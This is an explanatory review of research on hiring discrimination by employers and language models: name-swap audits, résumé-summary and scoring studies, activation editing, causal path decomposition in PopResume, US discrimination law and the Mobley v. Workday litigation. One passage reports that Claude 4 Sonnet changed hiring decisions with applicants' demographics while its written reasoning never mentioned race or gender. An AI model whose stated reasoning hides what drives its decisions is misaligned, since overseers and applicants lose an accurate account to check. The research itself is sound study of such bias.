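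Even a clear average gap is weak evidence of how many decisions depend on the name. A racial gap of 2.1 percentage points could in principle come from 2.1% of jobs, if employers contacted every White applicant and no Black applicants for those jobs. Kline and colleagues used the several applications sent to each job to estimate that employers discriminated in at least 7% of jobs. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) applied similar reasoning to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data and found that at least half of the employers who called back one, two or three of the four applicants discriminated by race.

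Language models show the same pattern. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two profiles different answers in 15% of the pairs. The answers favoured the Black name in about 9% of pairs and the White name in about 6%, for an average gap of 3 percentage points in favour of Black names. Some of these differences may come from the particular names rather than from race.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) credits JobFair, a 2024 benchmark, with distinguishing "level" bias, a shift in the average, from "spread" bias, a change in how widely outcomes vary. Nghiem and colleagues studied spread bias in résumé summaries, which some employers' software writes for recruiters or for another model. They made eight versions of each of 1,073 invented résumés, using names associated with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Four models from 2024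 wrote nearly a million summaries. In each summary, three sentences had to state facts from the résumé, and a fourth had to assess the applicant's fit for the job. The researchers told the models not to mention sensitive attributes, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name.

The summaries were almost identical on average across the eight groups. Average length differed by less than one word and average sentiment by no more than 0.01 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The differences appeared in a minority of the assessment sentences. In the summaries of one application for a chief executive's job, the version with an Asian woman's name mentioned an "ability to direct staff", while the version with a Black man's name listed "staff management" as something already done. A classifier that measures how strongly a text presents someone as taking initiative scored the first sentence 0.08 out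 of 1 and the second 0.90.

To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers had two models rate applicants' fit from 1 to 10 based on the résumé, the assessment sentence alone, or the full summary. The table covers summaries written by Gemma, with 5,000 sets of eight versions in each condition.

| Judge | Text rated | Sets whose ratings differ by 2 points or more | Pairs of versions on opposite sides of a cut-off at 6 |
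|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Assessment sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Assessment sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

If $k$ of the eight versions reach the cut-off, the share of pairs with different outcomes is $k(8-k)/28$. For example, if only one version misses the cut-off, seven of the 28 pairs differ.

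When the judges read the résumés, some race and gender groups consistently scored slightly higher than others. When they read only the assessment sentence, these differences disappeared for GPT-4o-mini and became negligible for Gemma, but individual ratings became much less stable. An auditor who checked only group averages would have approved the change. Ratings based on the full summary were about as stable as those based on the résumé, so the risk is greatest when a system passes on only the assessment. But among the tenth of applicants whose assessment sentences varied most, judges who read the full summary still gave ratings two or more points apart in 15.2% of sets, compared with 7.2% when they read the résumé.

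Nghiem and colleagues also generated each summary twice with the same name. Of the cases in which the assessment changed unusually strongly under a new name, 72% to 88% also changed unusually strongly when the name stayed the same, so the name was not always the cause. The researchers therefore suggest running each application twice and having a person review the unstable cases. This check requires no demographic data.

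When a system's output varies between runs, a changed score may not prove unfairness to an individual. Counterfactual fairness then compares the probabilities of each possible score, and one run per name is not enough to estimate them. The study also measured only ratings and cut-offs, not places in a ranking, where a two-point change might move an applicant past many rivals or none.

### Why the results conflict

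Some disagreements come from the choice of names. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, which first name was used within a given race and sex made no detectable difference to contact rates. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) found that race and sex explain nearly all the variation in contact rates across its 76 first names. Names within a group also suggest different family backgrounds, so these results are evidence that employers were responding mainly to race.

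Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models that retrieve résumés for a job can be as sensitive to edits with no demographic meaning as to demographic ones. An audit therefore needs a control, such as replacing one White man's name with another. Ul Haq and colleagues used only two names per group for most comparisons, so one unusual name could have strongly affected the results.

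An auditor can also check whether the model associates the names with the intended race and gender. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) did this by asking the model for each applicant's race and gender. When the model answered, its answers closely matched the intended ones. In the same audit, translating the prompt into another language and back changed the measured effects only modestly.

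Stating an applicant's ethnicity can have a different effect from implying it with a name. JEV scored CVs with Asian names 0.11 points lower than CVs with White names, but stating that an applicant was Asian made almost no difference. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that names account for most of JEV's remaining bias. Their figures are more mixed, because stating an African origin raised scores by 0.37 points, while African names raised them by only 0.11.

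Evidence from one country may not apply in another. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes two studies from India with different results. In one, language models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. The other changed names associated with gender, caste and region in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

Results also depend on whether a model rates applications or ranks them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) published their analysis plan in advance and tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The choice between rating and ranking made about as much difference as the names did. *Can AI Judge You?* attributes this to ties and to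 a preference for applications in a particular place in the list.

Both problems are easy to reproduce. If a model rates two applicants 8 out of 10, the ratings show no difference, but a ranking has to put one of them first. Suppose the model breaks such ties by choosing the first applicant 70% of the time, whatever the names. If applicants with Black names come first in 55% of the pairs, they will win

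$$0.55\times0.70+0.45\times0.30=0.52$$

of the comparisons. The audit would report a four-point advantage that comes entirely from the order. Presenting every pair in both orders removes this error. Ratings have the opposite weakness, because a coarse scale can hide a small preference that would decide every close comparison in a ranking.

### Instructions and activation editing

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. This worked in earlier tests, but they used short, artificial prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated the tests with details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture.

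With the simple prompts, instructions against bias kept racial gaps in interview rates below two percentage points in four open models. After the researchers added text about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. Asking commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

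Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The procedure has three steps.

1. Average the activations for texts about members of each of two groups. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction $u$ of length 1.
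2. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
3. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation $v$ with

$$v'=v-\left(\langle v,u\rangle-b\right)u .$$

The product $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the activation's position along the direction. If the positions average 3 for men's texts and 1 for women's, the edit moves every activation to 2 and leaves its components perpendicular to the direction unchanged. The researchers made this edit for race and gender in every layer.

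The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below one. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The edit also reduced the gap when the only signal of race was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, the models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the directions in a separate set of invented texts, so this reduction is evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

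An employer can use this method only with access to the model's activations, which commercial services usually do not provide. The tests measured interview decisions rather than rankings, and in a ranking even a very small remaining difference could decide the order of similar applicants. Neither the edit nor an instruction would give Dana the two years of experience she lacks. A model with no race or gender gap could still penalise disabled applicants.

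A language model's activations can also reveal differences that an audit of its decisions misses. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction in activation space associated with expertise, and moving activations along it changed hiring rates in every model tested. Tests of behaviour often underestimated how differently the models represented applicants of different races and genders.

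### Can race or sex be switched?

Some scholars deny that changing the name on a résumé isolates race or sex. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that a racial category consists partly of social relations and meanings, such as where people live, how others treat them and what others expect of them. Race therefore can't be switched while the rest of the person stays the same, and holding these things fixed to change "only race" removes much of what makes race matter. She argues that identifying discrimination requires an account of what the category is and why a given treatment of its members is wrong, which a comparison of outcomes cannot supply.

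Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend this argument to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). An arrow from gender to experience represents gender as a separate thing that causes experience. Suppose that in some society, part of what it means to be a woman is being expected to interrupt one's career to care for relatives. A woman's shorter career is then not simply an effect of her gender, and the arrow treats part of the category as one of its effects. An intervention also requires changing one equation in the model while the others stay the same, which is impossible if the others describe relations that partly make up the category.

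In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), Greiner and Rubin had already proposed a way to avoid some of these difficulties. They define the cause as the decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex, not the race or sex itself. An experimenter can vary this perception at random, for instance by changing the name on a résumé. The effect begins when the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic, and everything settled before then, such as education, counts as background. Kline and colleagues describe their experiment in similar terms. They add that an employer whose decision depends on perceived race or sex has engaged in disparate treatment, which US law forbids.

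This is a convincing defence of treating the contact gaps as causal effects. Whatever race is, employers treated the same documents differently because of the names. The argument is also close to the legal test that Pearl used to explain direct effects.

The defence works by leaving out everything that happened before the employer opened the application. If women have less experience because earlier employers discriminated against them, that counts as background, as do the ten points Dana loses because of it. The defence does not extend to the larger counterfactual that counterfactual fairness requires, in which Dana has a man's career.

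In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better credentials increased callbacks less for Black names than for White ones. On Greiner and Rubin's account, this is part of the effect of perceived race. Kohler-Hausmann's argument suggests instead that the same credentials meant something different to employers once the name had changed, so the two résumés were never equivalent. The callback rates fit both descriptions, so they don't settle what a perception of race contains. The two descriptions differ on which other lines of the résumé an auditor should keep the same. A college is a harder case than a name because it can also indicate prestige or region. Bertrand and Mullainathan used names instead of affiliations with minority groups for a similar reason.

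An auditor testing a language model can change the text and measure the result without settling what race is. But calling that result an effect of perceived race requires evidence about how the model uses the name. The model's ability to state the applicant's race is weak evidence, since it may not use race in its decision. The college experiment by Karvonen and Marks provides better evidence, because altering the model's internal representation of race changed its hiring decisions.

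## Separating qualifications from proxies in résumé screening

A name-swap audit misses the ten points that Dana loses through experience, because it compares men and women with identical careers. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés in which gender and race are related to education and experience roughly as they are in the US population. They had language models score the résumés, and then they split the gap between groups into a part that comes through qualifications, a part that comes through names and addresses, and a direct part that comes through neither.

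### Building the résumés

Yu and colleagues started from the 2023 American Community Survey. They picked five occupations at random from the twenty largest and kept only employed people aged 18 to 44. This gave them 17,632 nurses, 16,188 schoolteachers, 13,370 software developers, 7,784 accountants and 5,910 construction labourers, along with each person's gender, race, age, state and level of education.

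To estimate years of experience, the researchers trained a model on another survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows US households over time. The model predicted experience from the other characteristics. The researchers then drew each person's years from a bell curve around the prediction, cut off at zero and at the number of years since the person turned 18. They drew first names from Social Security records by gender and age, and surnames from census records by race. They used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers.

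First names depend only on gender and age, so only surnames carry information about race. A first name like Lakisha, which Bertrand and Mullainathan used to signal race, is no more common among the Black applicants than among the White ones.

Four models scored the text of each résumé, and four scored an image of it, with and without an artificial photograph. Each model received a job description and rated the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging current hiring software.

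### Two paths and two orders of change

Yu and colleagues treat education and years of experience as resolving variables and call the path through them "business necessity", a legal term. They treat name and state as proxies and call the path through them "redlining". Race and age are background variables when gender is the protected attribute.

Write $E(a,b,r)$ for the average score when gender itself is $a$, qualifications are what they would have been under gender $b$, and proxies are what they would have been under gender $r$. With $m$ for men and $f$ for women,

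$$\text{Direct effect}=E(m,f,f)-E(f,f,f),\qquad \text{Indirect effect}=E(m,m,m)-E(m,f,f).$$

Positive effects favour men. Splitting the indirect effect requires changing the qualifications and the proxies one after the other, and the order can affect the result. Suppose the four averages for $a=m$ are as follows.

| | Women's names and states | Men's names and states |
|---|---|---|
| Women's qualifications | 70 | 73 |
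| Men's qualifications | 74 | 80 |

Changing qualifications first adds four points, and changing proxies then adds six. In the other order, proxies add three points and qualifications add seven. Yu and colleagues average the two orders:

$$\text{Through qualifications}=\tfrac12\left[E(m,m,m)-E(m,f,m)+E(m,m,f)-E(m,f,f)\right]$$

$$\text{Through proxies}=\tfrac12\left[E(m,m,m)-E(m,m,f)+E(m,f,m)-E(m,f,f)\right]$$

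Here the qualifications get 5.5 points and the proxies 4.5, which add up to the indirect effect of ten. The average is a convention for dividing the extra three points that appear only when both change, because the scores don't determine how much of that extra belongs to each path.

Some paths go through both kinds of mediator. Race may influence which state a person lives in, and the state may influence how much experience the person has. Yu and colleagues' definitions count this path as a proxy effect because it passes through the state. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, instead permit any path that contains at least one resolving variable. Their rule can make the permitted effect impossible to calculate without stronger assumptions, because the permitted path (race → state → experience → score) begins with the same arrow as the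 forbidden path (race → state → score). They show that the problem disappears if the user also accepts every variable through which the protected attribute affects a resolving variable. An employer who accepts experience would then have to accept the state too.

### Estimating an average that no group has

No group in the data corresponds to $E(m,m,f)$, the average for men with men's qualifications but women's names and states. Yu and colleagues estimate this average with a doubly robust method, which combines predictions with weights.

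1. Divide the résumés at random into five parts. Fit the models on four parts and apply them to the fifth, then rotate, so that no résumé helps to predict its own score.
2. Fit a model that predicts the score from gender, qualifications, proxies and background. Average its predictions for men over the qualifications that men have, then over the names and states that women have.
3. Fit models that estimate how likely someone with a given type of name, region and background is to be a man or a woman. Use them to give heavy weights to men whose names and states resemble women's.
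4. Calculate how far the predictions miss for the weighted men, and add this average error to the result of step 2.
5. Average the results for the five parts.

If the model in step 2 predicts an average of 80, but the weighted men score three points below its predictions, the corrected estimate is 77. The full method makes this kind of correction at each of three stages of averaging.

The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good. This protection fails if both are bad, but when both are only slightly wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of the two errors, so an error of 0.1 in each contributes only about 0.01.

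### What the models appeared to do

Yu and colleagues tested four models on each of three résumé formats, across five occupations and two protected attributes, for a total of 120 cases. In 80 cases, the résumé had no photograph and did not state gender or race, but they still found a statistically significant direct effect in 49 of them. They conclude that models infer the protected attribute from the rest of the résumé and use it.

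In 53 of the 120 cases, both the qualifications and the proxies had a significant effect, and in 38 of those 53 the published estimates of the two effects have opposite signs. For software developers, the four text models gave men between 1.4 and 2.8 points more through education and experience, but gave women between 0.7 and 2.5 points more through name and state. These effects partly offset each other, so an audit of only the total gaps, which ranged from 0.2 points in favour of women to 1.2 in favour of men, would have missed both.

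Yu and colleagues use the term "masked by cancellation" more narrowly, for cases where the direct and indirect effects are both significant but have opposite signs, and the total effect is not significant. They found this in six of the 120 cases. Qualifications were the only significant path in another six, and proxies were the only significant path in six more.

Most effects were small. For race, the largest total effect without photographs was 4.3 points in favour of non-White accountants, from Mistral-7B. For gender, it was 2.8 points in favour of women applying as construction labourers, from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

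Photographs had a much larger effect in one case, raising the direct effect in favour of male construction labourers from 0.1 to 7.4 points in InternVL2-8B, an open model that reads images. Yu and colleagues report that adding a photograph noticeably enlarged the direct effect in eight of 20 pairs of cases. If these are the 20 pairs for gender, the estimated direct effect grew in twelve and shrank in the other eight, so photographs did not consistently enlarge it. For race, photographs led GPT-4o to favour non-White applicants directly by 0.4 to 0.9 points in four of the five occupations.

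### A direct effect with no direct route

If a model is given only the text of a résumé, the applicant's gender can affect the output only through that text. In these résumés, the only things that differ systematically between men and women of the same age and race are the name, the state, the education and the experience, all of which are mediators. If the calculation included these four in full, the direct effect would have to be zero in all 80 cases without photographs.

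Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the model infers gender from the name and uses it. This effect passes through the name, so by their own definitions it belongs to the proxy path. One could treat the inferred gender as a separate variable, but changing it while keeping the name would require something like Karvonen and Marks's edits to a model's activations.

One likely source of the 49 direct effects is that the estimator uses coarser versions of the mediators than the model received. To make the calculation stable, Yu and colleagues sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, with a cut-off at 75% of the people who have the name, and added a similar label for age. They also reduced surnames to four categories, 50 states to four regions and seven levels of education to three.

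Suppose two equally common names both count as neutral. Men make up 70% of the people with the first name and 30% of those with the second, and the model scores the first name two points higher. Among applicants with neutral names, men then gain $0.7\times2=1.4$ points on average and women $0.3\times2=0.6$. Because the estimator treats the two names as identical, it attributes the 0.8-point difference to gender itself, even though the model responded only to the name.

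The same can happen with education, because the estimator puts associate's and bachelor's degrees in the same category. If a larger share of male than female nurses in that category have a bachelor's degree, and the model rewards it, part of the effect through qualifications will look like direct discrimination.

Yu and colleagues did not treat the photograph as a mediator, so any effect it has counts as direct. The jump from 0.1 to 7.4 points for construction labourers is therefore much better evidence that an applicant's apparent gender affected a model's output, although the generated faces may also have differed in hairstyle or glasses.

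### Too few men with women's names

Finer categories would reduce this error but worsen another. To estimate the score of men with women's names, the method needs data on some men who have them. Statisticians call this requirement overlap, or positivity. It means that every combination the calculation uses must occur often enough to learn from. First names nearly determine gender, so these combinations rarely occur.

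Imagine that half of the applicants are women, and that one man in 200 has a female-typical name and one woman in 200 a male-typical one. Leaving out race, age and state, the weight in step 3 for a man with name type $r$ is

$$w=\frac{P(f\mid r)}{P(m\mid r)}\cdot\frac{1}{P(f)} .$$

For a man with a female-typical name, this is $(0.995/0.005)/0.5=398$. For a man with a male-typical name, it is about 0.01, so one résumé in 400 carries more than 99% of the weight. The problem is worse in a field with few men. If an eighth of the 17,632 nurses were men, about eleven of them would have female-typical names. The prediction model in step 2 would have only the same eleven people to learn from, so both halves of the doubly robust method are weak for men with female-typical names.

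The estimates look like what we would expect if the method has trouble separating gender from name. They include every gender case without photographs in which the direct effect exceeded two points in either direction.

| Model and occupation | Total | Direct | Through name and state | Through education and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, teachers | 1.6 | 5.5 | −4.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, accountants | 1.1 | 5.3 | −6.2 | 2.0 |
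| Mistral-7B, nurses | −1.6 | 3.4 | −4.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accountants | 2.3 | 3.4 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (image), labourers | 0.6 | 3.0 | −2.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (image), teachers | 0.2 | 2.4 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| Mistral-7B, labourers | 0.2 | −2.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accountants | 1.2 | 2.2 | −2.6 | 1.6 |

In every row, the name and state have an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. The data probably determine the sum of the two effects fairly well but not how to divide it. Read literally, the first row would mean that Mistral adds five and a half points for a teacher being a man and subtracts four for his having a man's name and address, although it can only infer that he is a man from the résumé.

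The published uncertainty ranges fit this reading. In Mistral's results for teachers, the 95% confidence interval is 1.3 to 2.0 points for the total effect but 3.0 to 7.8 for the direct effect. By contrast, more people can be compared when estimating race effects, because many Black and White Americans share surnames. Mistral's large race effect for accountants consists of a direct effect of 2.9 points and an effect through proxies of 1.4 points. Both favour non-White applicants, so they do not cancel.

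All six cases of "masking by cancellation" also come from résumés without photographs. The most striking is Mistral's for construction labourers, in the table above. A real direct effect can't have been masked there. Effects through different parts of the résumé may well cancel, as they seem to for software developers, but these six cases are weak evidence that they do.

The effects through qualifications are probably more reliable than the direct and proxy effects. Their confidence intervals are usually narrower where names cause problems. For Mistral's teachers, the interval is 0.9 points wide, compared with 4.8 for the direct effect and 4.4 for the proxy effect.

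A simpler test could avoid most of these problems. Yu and colleagues control the program that writes the résumés, so they could take each man's profile, draw a new name and state from the women's distribution, and have the model score the new résumé. The average score would estimate $E(m,m,f)$ for text résumés without weights, categories or rare men. Drawing education and experience from the women's distribution instead would give the qualification effect. This amounts to a name-swap audit with a realistic distribution of careers added. Nobody can run this test on real applicants' past outcomes, so analyzing those would require the estimator and records of every common cause. For future work, Yu and colleagues instead suggest building models with a known bias along one path and checking whether the method recovers it.

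### Chance findings and missing ones

Yu and colleagues estimated five effects in each of 120 cases, 600 in all, and called an effect significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They don't mention correcting for multiple tests. If every true effect were zero and the intervals were accurate, about 30 of the 600 would still count as significant. That includes about four of the 80 direct effects without photographs, so chance doesn't explain the 49 they found. Chance is a bigger concern for the patterns that occur in only six of the 120 cases.

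Another weakness of those patterns is that Yu and colleagues define a "negligible" effect as one that is not statistically significant, and they require the other effects to be negligible before concluding that a gap comes only from qualifications. For Llama-3.1-8B's ratings of teachers, the qualification effect is 0.8 points in favour of men, and the proxy effect is close to zero. But the interval for the proxy effect runs from −0.6 to 0.7, so the proxies could matter nearly as much as the qualifications. An employer therefore couldn't use this result to show that its software rewards only qualifications.

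### From points to interviews

Models with the same average score gap between men and women can differ in how many people they exclude from interviews. Suppose a model gives only scores of 75 and 85, and gives 85 to 50% of men and 40% of women. The average gap is one point. If the employer interviews everyone above 80, women's selection rate is four-fifths of men's. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of a possible problem. If the model instead gave every man 85 and every woman 84, the average gap would still be one point, but everyone would pass the cut-off of 80. In a ranked list, however, every man would come before every woman.

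To audit a shortlist, an auditor would replace the score with a variable that is 1 if the applicant reaches the top $k$ against a fixed set of rivals and 0 otherwise, then recompute each effect. This can change how the total effect is split between paths. For example, suppose a woman scores 76 and the cut-off is 80. A man's typical qualifications would add three points to her score, and a man's name would add two. Measured in points, the qualifications path accounts for three and the name path for two, regardless of which change is made first. But neither change alone would get her an interview, while both together would raise her score to 81. The whole effect on the interview is therefore attributed to whichever change is made second, so averaging over the two orders assigns half of the lost interview to each path.

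That matters because, under Yu and colleagues' labels, half of her lost interview would now count as legitimate.

### Business necessity is not a list of variables

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, even a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Yu and colleagues explain that the employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. They see this as a causal question of whether the disparity arises through permissible or impermissible paths.

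The comparison is helpful, but the two match less closely than their labels suggest. Courts don't treat education as a necessity for every job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, the Supreme Court struck down a high-school diploma requirement because the employer had not shown that it was related to performance in the jobs concerned. A plaintiff can also win by identifying an equally useful practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. A significant effect through education and experience therefore shows which defence the employer will have to make, but does not establish that defence.

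An effect through state of residence can be lawful, for example if an employer needs somebody who can start on site on Monday. Yu and colleagues note that their classification is only one possibility and could differ between countries, industries and jobs.

Cancelling paths raise a harder legal question: whether a plaintiff can challenge one path when the overall result is balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a smaller share of Black than White candidates passed a written test, and the employer made up for it by promoting more of the Black candidates who passed. The Supreme Court held that a balanced final result was no defence to a claim about the test. But that test was a separate stage, whereas a language model produces one score, and Title VII allows a plaintiff to treat a decision process as a single practice when its elements can't be separated for analysis. A convincing path-by-path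 audit might support an argument that the elements behind the score can be separated, but estimates as unstable as those in the table would make that argument weak.

### Changing one thing at a time

The causal test for discriminatory treatment differs from the one for discriminatory impact. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination, describes the "but for" test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. An outcome can have several but-for causes, and an employer cannot avoid liability for one by pointing to another.

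The but-for test is limited because its result depends on which applicant it starts from. A man with a typical man's qualifications scores 81. With a woman's name, he would score 79 and lose the interview, so the name is a but-for cause. The woman who scored 76 would score only 78 with a man's name, so she would have been rejected anyway. The path effect averages over changing the name before and after the qualifications, whereas the but-for test starts from what actually happened to one person.

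The result also depends on which variable stays fixed when sex changes. The Court held attraction to men fixed, comparing a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and only the man would have been fired. The employers preferred to hold sexual orientation fixed, comparing a gay man with a lesbian, both of whom they would have fired. People can disagree in the same way about whether to hold experience fixed for Dana.

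*Bostock* also stresses that Title VII protects individuals. An employer who discriminates against some women and an equal number of men is liable to both, even if the average effect of sex is zero.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent US case on hiring software has so far dealt with more basic questions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that companies using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Judge Rita Lin rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue on disparate impact. Workday denies wrongdoing and argues that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

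In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join an age-discrimination claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Under the order, the plaintiffs must eventually prove a significant disparity, the specific practice at issue, and a causal relationship between the practice and the disparity. This last requirement concerns whether using the tool produces the disparity, whereas the path effects in *PopResume* concern whether gender or race changes the score.

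The order also holds that an applicant's qualifications are not an element of a disparate-impact claim, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Plaintiffs can therefore establish liability with evidence of the system's effect on a group, without estimating what score a particular plaintiff would have had at age 35. Individual qualifications may matter later, for damages.

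Judge Lin has since widened the case by ruling, on March 6, 2026, that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). In July, the court refused Workday an immediate appeal (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In April 2025, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*), and private lawsuits have become more important to the doctrine since then.

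The judge's ruling of June 22, 2026 comes closest to addressing a claim about causal paths. One plaintiff alleges that the tools screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Workday wanted this theory dismissed as unauthorised, but the judge let it proceed. She has not decided whether it is true. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications".

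A single line of a résumé could be both a qualification and a proxy, but dividing mediators into these two groups assumes that each belongs in only one. A gap for cancer treatment shortens a person's work experience, which *PopResume* counts as a qualification, and it also signals illness. Mobley's degree is a qualification too, but it is from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that the name could indicate his race.

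Evidence about the tools' effects has been hard to get. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its internal bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. The court also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, which Workday did not legally control (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday did have to produce the workforce reports it files with the government about its own staff. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the court said that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value" in showing disparate impact.

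The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent wider classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday contends that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Workday also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features, and the same from nearly 500 that had not.

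Comparing employers with and without the tool does address the court's causal question, but equal rejection rates among older applicants would not settle it. What matters is whether the gap between older and younger applicants is larger where the tool is on. If $q$ is a rejection rate, the comparison is

$$\left(q^{\text{on}}_{40+}-q^{\text{on}}_{<40}\right)-\left(q^{\text{off}}_{40+}-q^{\text{off}}_{<40}\right).$$

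If employers that use the tool reject 95% of older applicants and 85% of younger ones, while employers that don't use it reject 95% of both, the gap between age groups is ten points with the tool and zero without it. Older applicants are rejected at the same rate in both cases. Even if all four rates were known, the two sets of employers might differ in other ways. Declarations from people over 40 supply at most two of the four rates.

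Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has not ruled on whether Workday's tools produce a disparity, whether they cause it, or whether business necessity would justify it.

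## Estimation when causes are hidden or the causal graph is uncertain

Even complete records on every applicant can leave a causal effect undetermined. An effect is identified if enough data of the available kind would determine it. If it is not identified, adding more applicants will not determine it.

### What each criterion needs

Estimating the total effect of gender on an applicant's score requires less information than estimating other causal quantities. If nothing affects both gender and the score, the total effect is the average score gap between men and women, even if the employer didn't record other variables.

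| Quantity | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Total effect of gender on the score | No unrecorded cause of both gender and the score |
| Direct effect, or any criterion that fixes the mediators | In addition, no unrecorded cause of both a mediator and the score |
| Effect along chosen paths | In addition, no variable that passes the effect of gender along both a permitted and a forbidden path |
| One applicant's counterfactual score | Equations of a known form, because nobody is observed both as a man and as a woman |

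The direct and indirect effects are usually justified by an assumption that statisticians call sequential ignorability. Let $Z$ be background that gender does not affect, such as age. The assumption has two parts:

$$\{S_{a',m},\,M_a\}\perp A\mid Z,\qquad S_{a',m}\perp M_a\mid A=a,\,Z .$$

In hiring, the first part means that gender is as good as random among applicants of the same age. The second means that experience is as good as random among women of the same age, so those with more experience must not differ from the others in anything else that affects the score. Suppose an applicant's mother runs a firm in the trade, which gets the applicant early work and a good word with the interviewer. If nobody records the mother's firm, the second part fails. An experiment that assigned gender at random would guarantee the first part but not the second, because applicants would still acquire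 their experience in their own ways.

An auditor who can rerun the software with every input it used can measure the direct effect without this assumption by changing one input at a time. The assumption matters when people assigned the scores, or when the software used an input that is missing from the auditor's data.

### A real penalty estimated as zero

A short calculation shows how much damage one hidden cause can do. Let $A=1$ for women, $X$ be skill and $Y$ the score, and leave out constants:

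$$X=aA+e,\qquad Y=bX+cA+u,\qquad u=\lambda e+\text{noise}.$$

Here $a$ is the skill gap, $b$ is the value of a point of skill, and $c$ is the direct effect of being a woman. The hidden cause makes the two error terms move together, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly. Since $e=X-aA$, we can substitute it into the equation for the score:

$$Y=(b+\lambda)X+(c-\lambda a)A+\text{noise}.$$

A regression of score on skill and gender therefore estimates the direct effect as $c-\lambda a$. If women average one point less skill ($a=-1$), lose 0.3 points of score directly ($c=-0.3$) and $\lambda=0.3$, the estimate is $-0.3+0.3=0$. The full results with $b=1$ are as follows.

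| Effect of being a woman | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.3 | 0 |
| Through skill | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Total | −1.3 | −1.3 |

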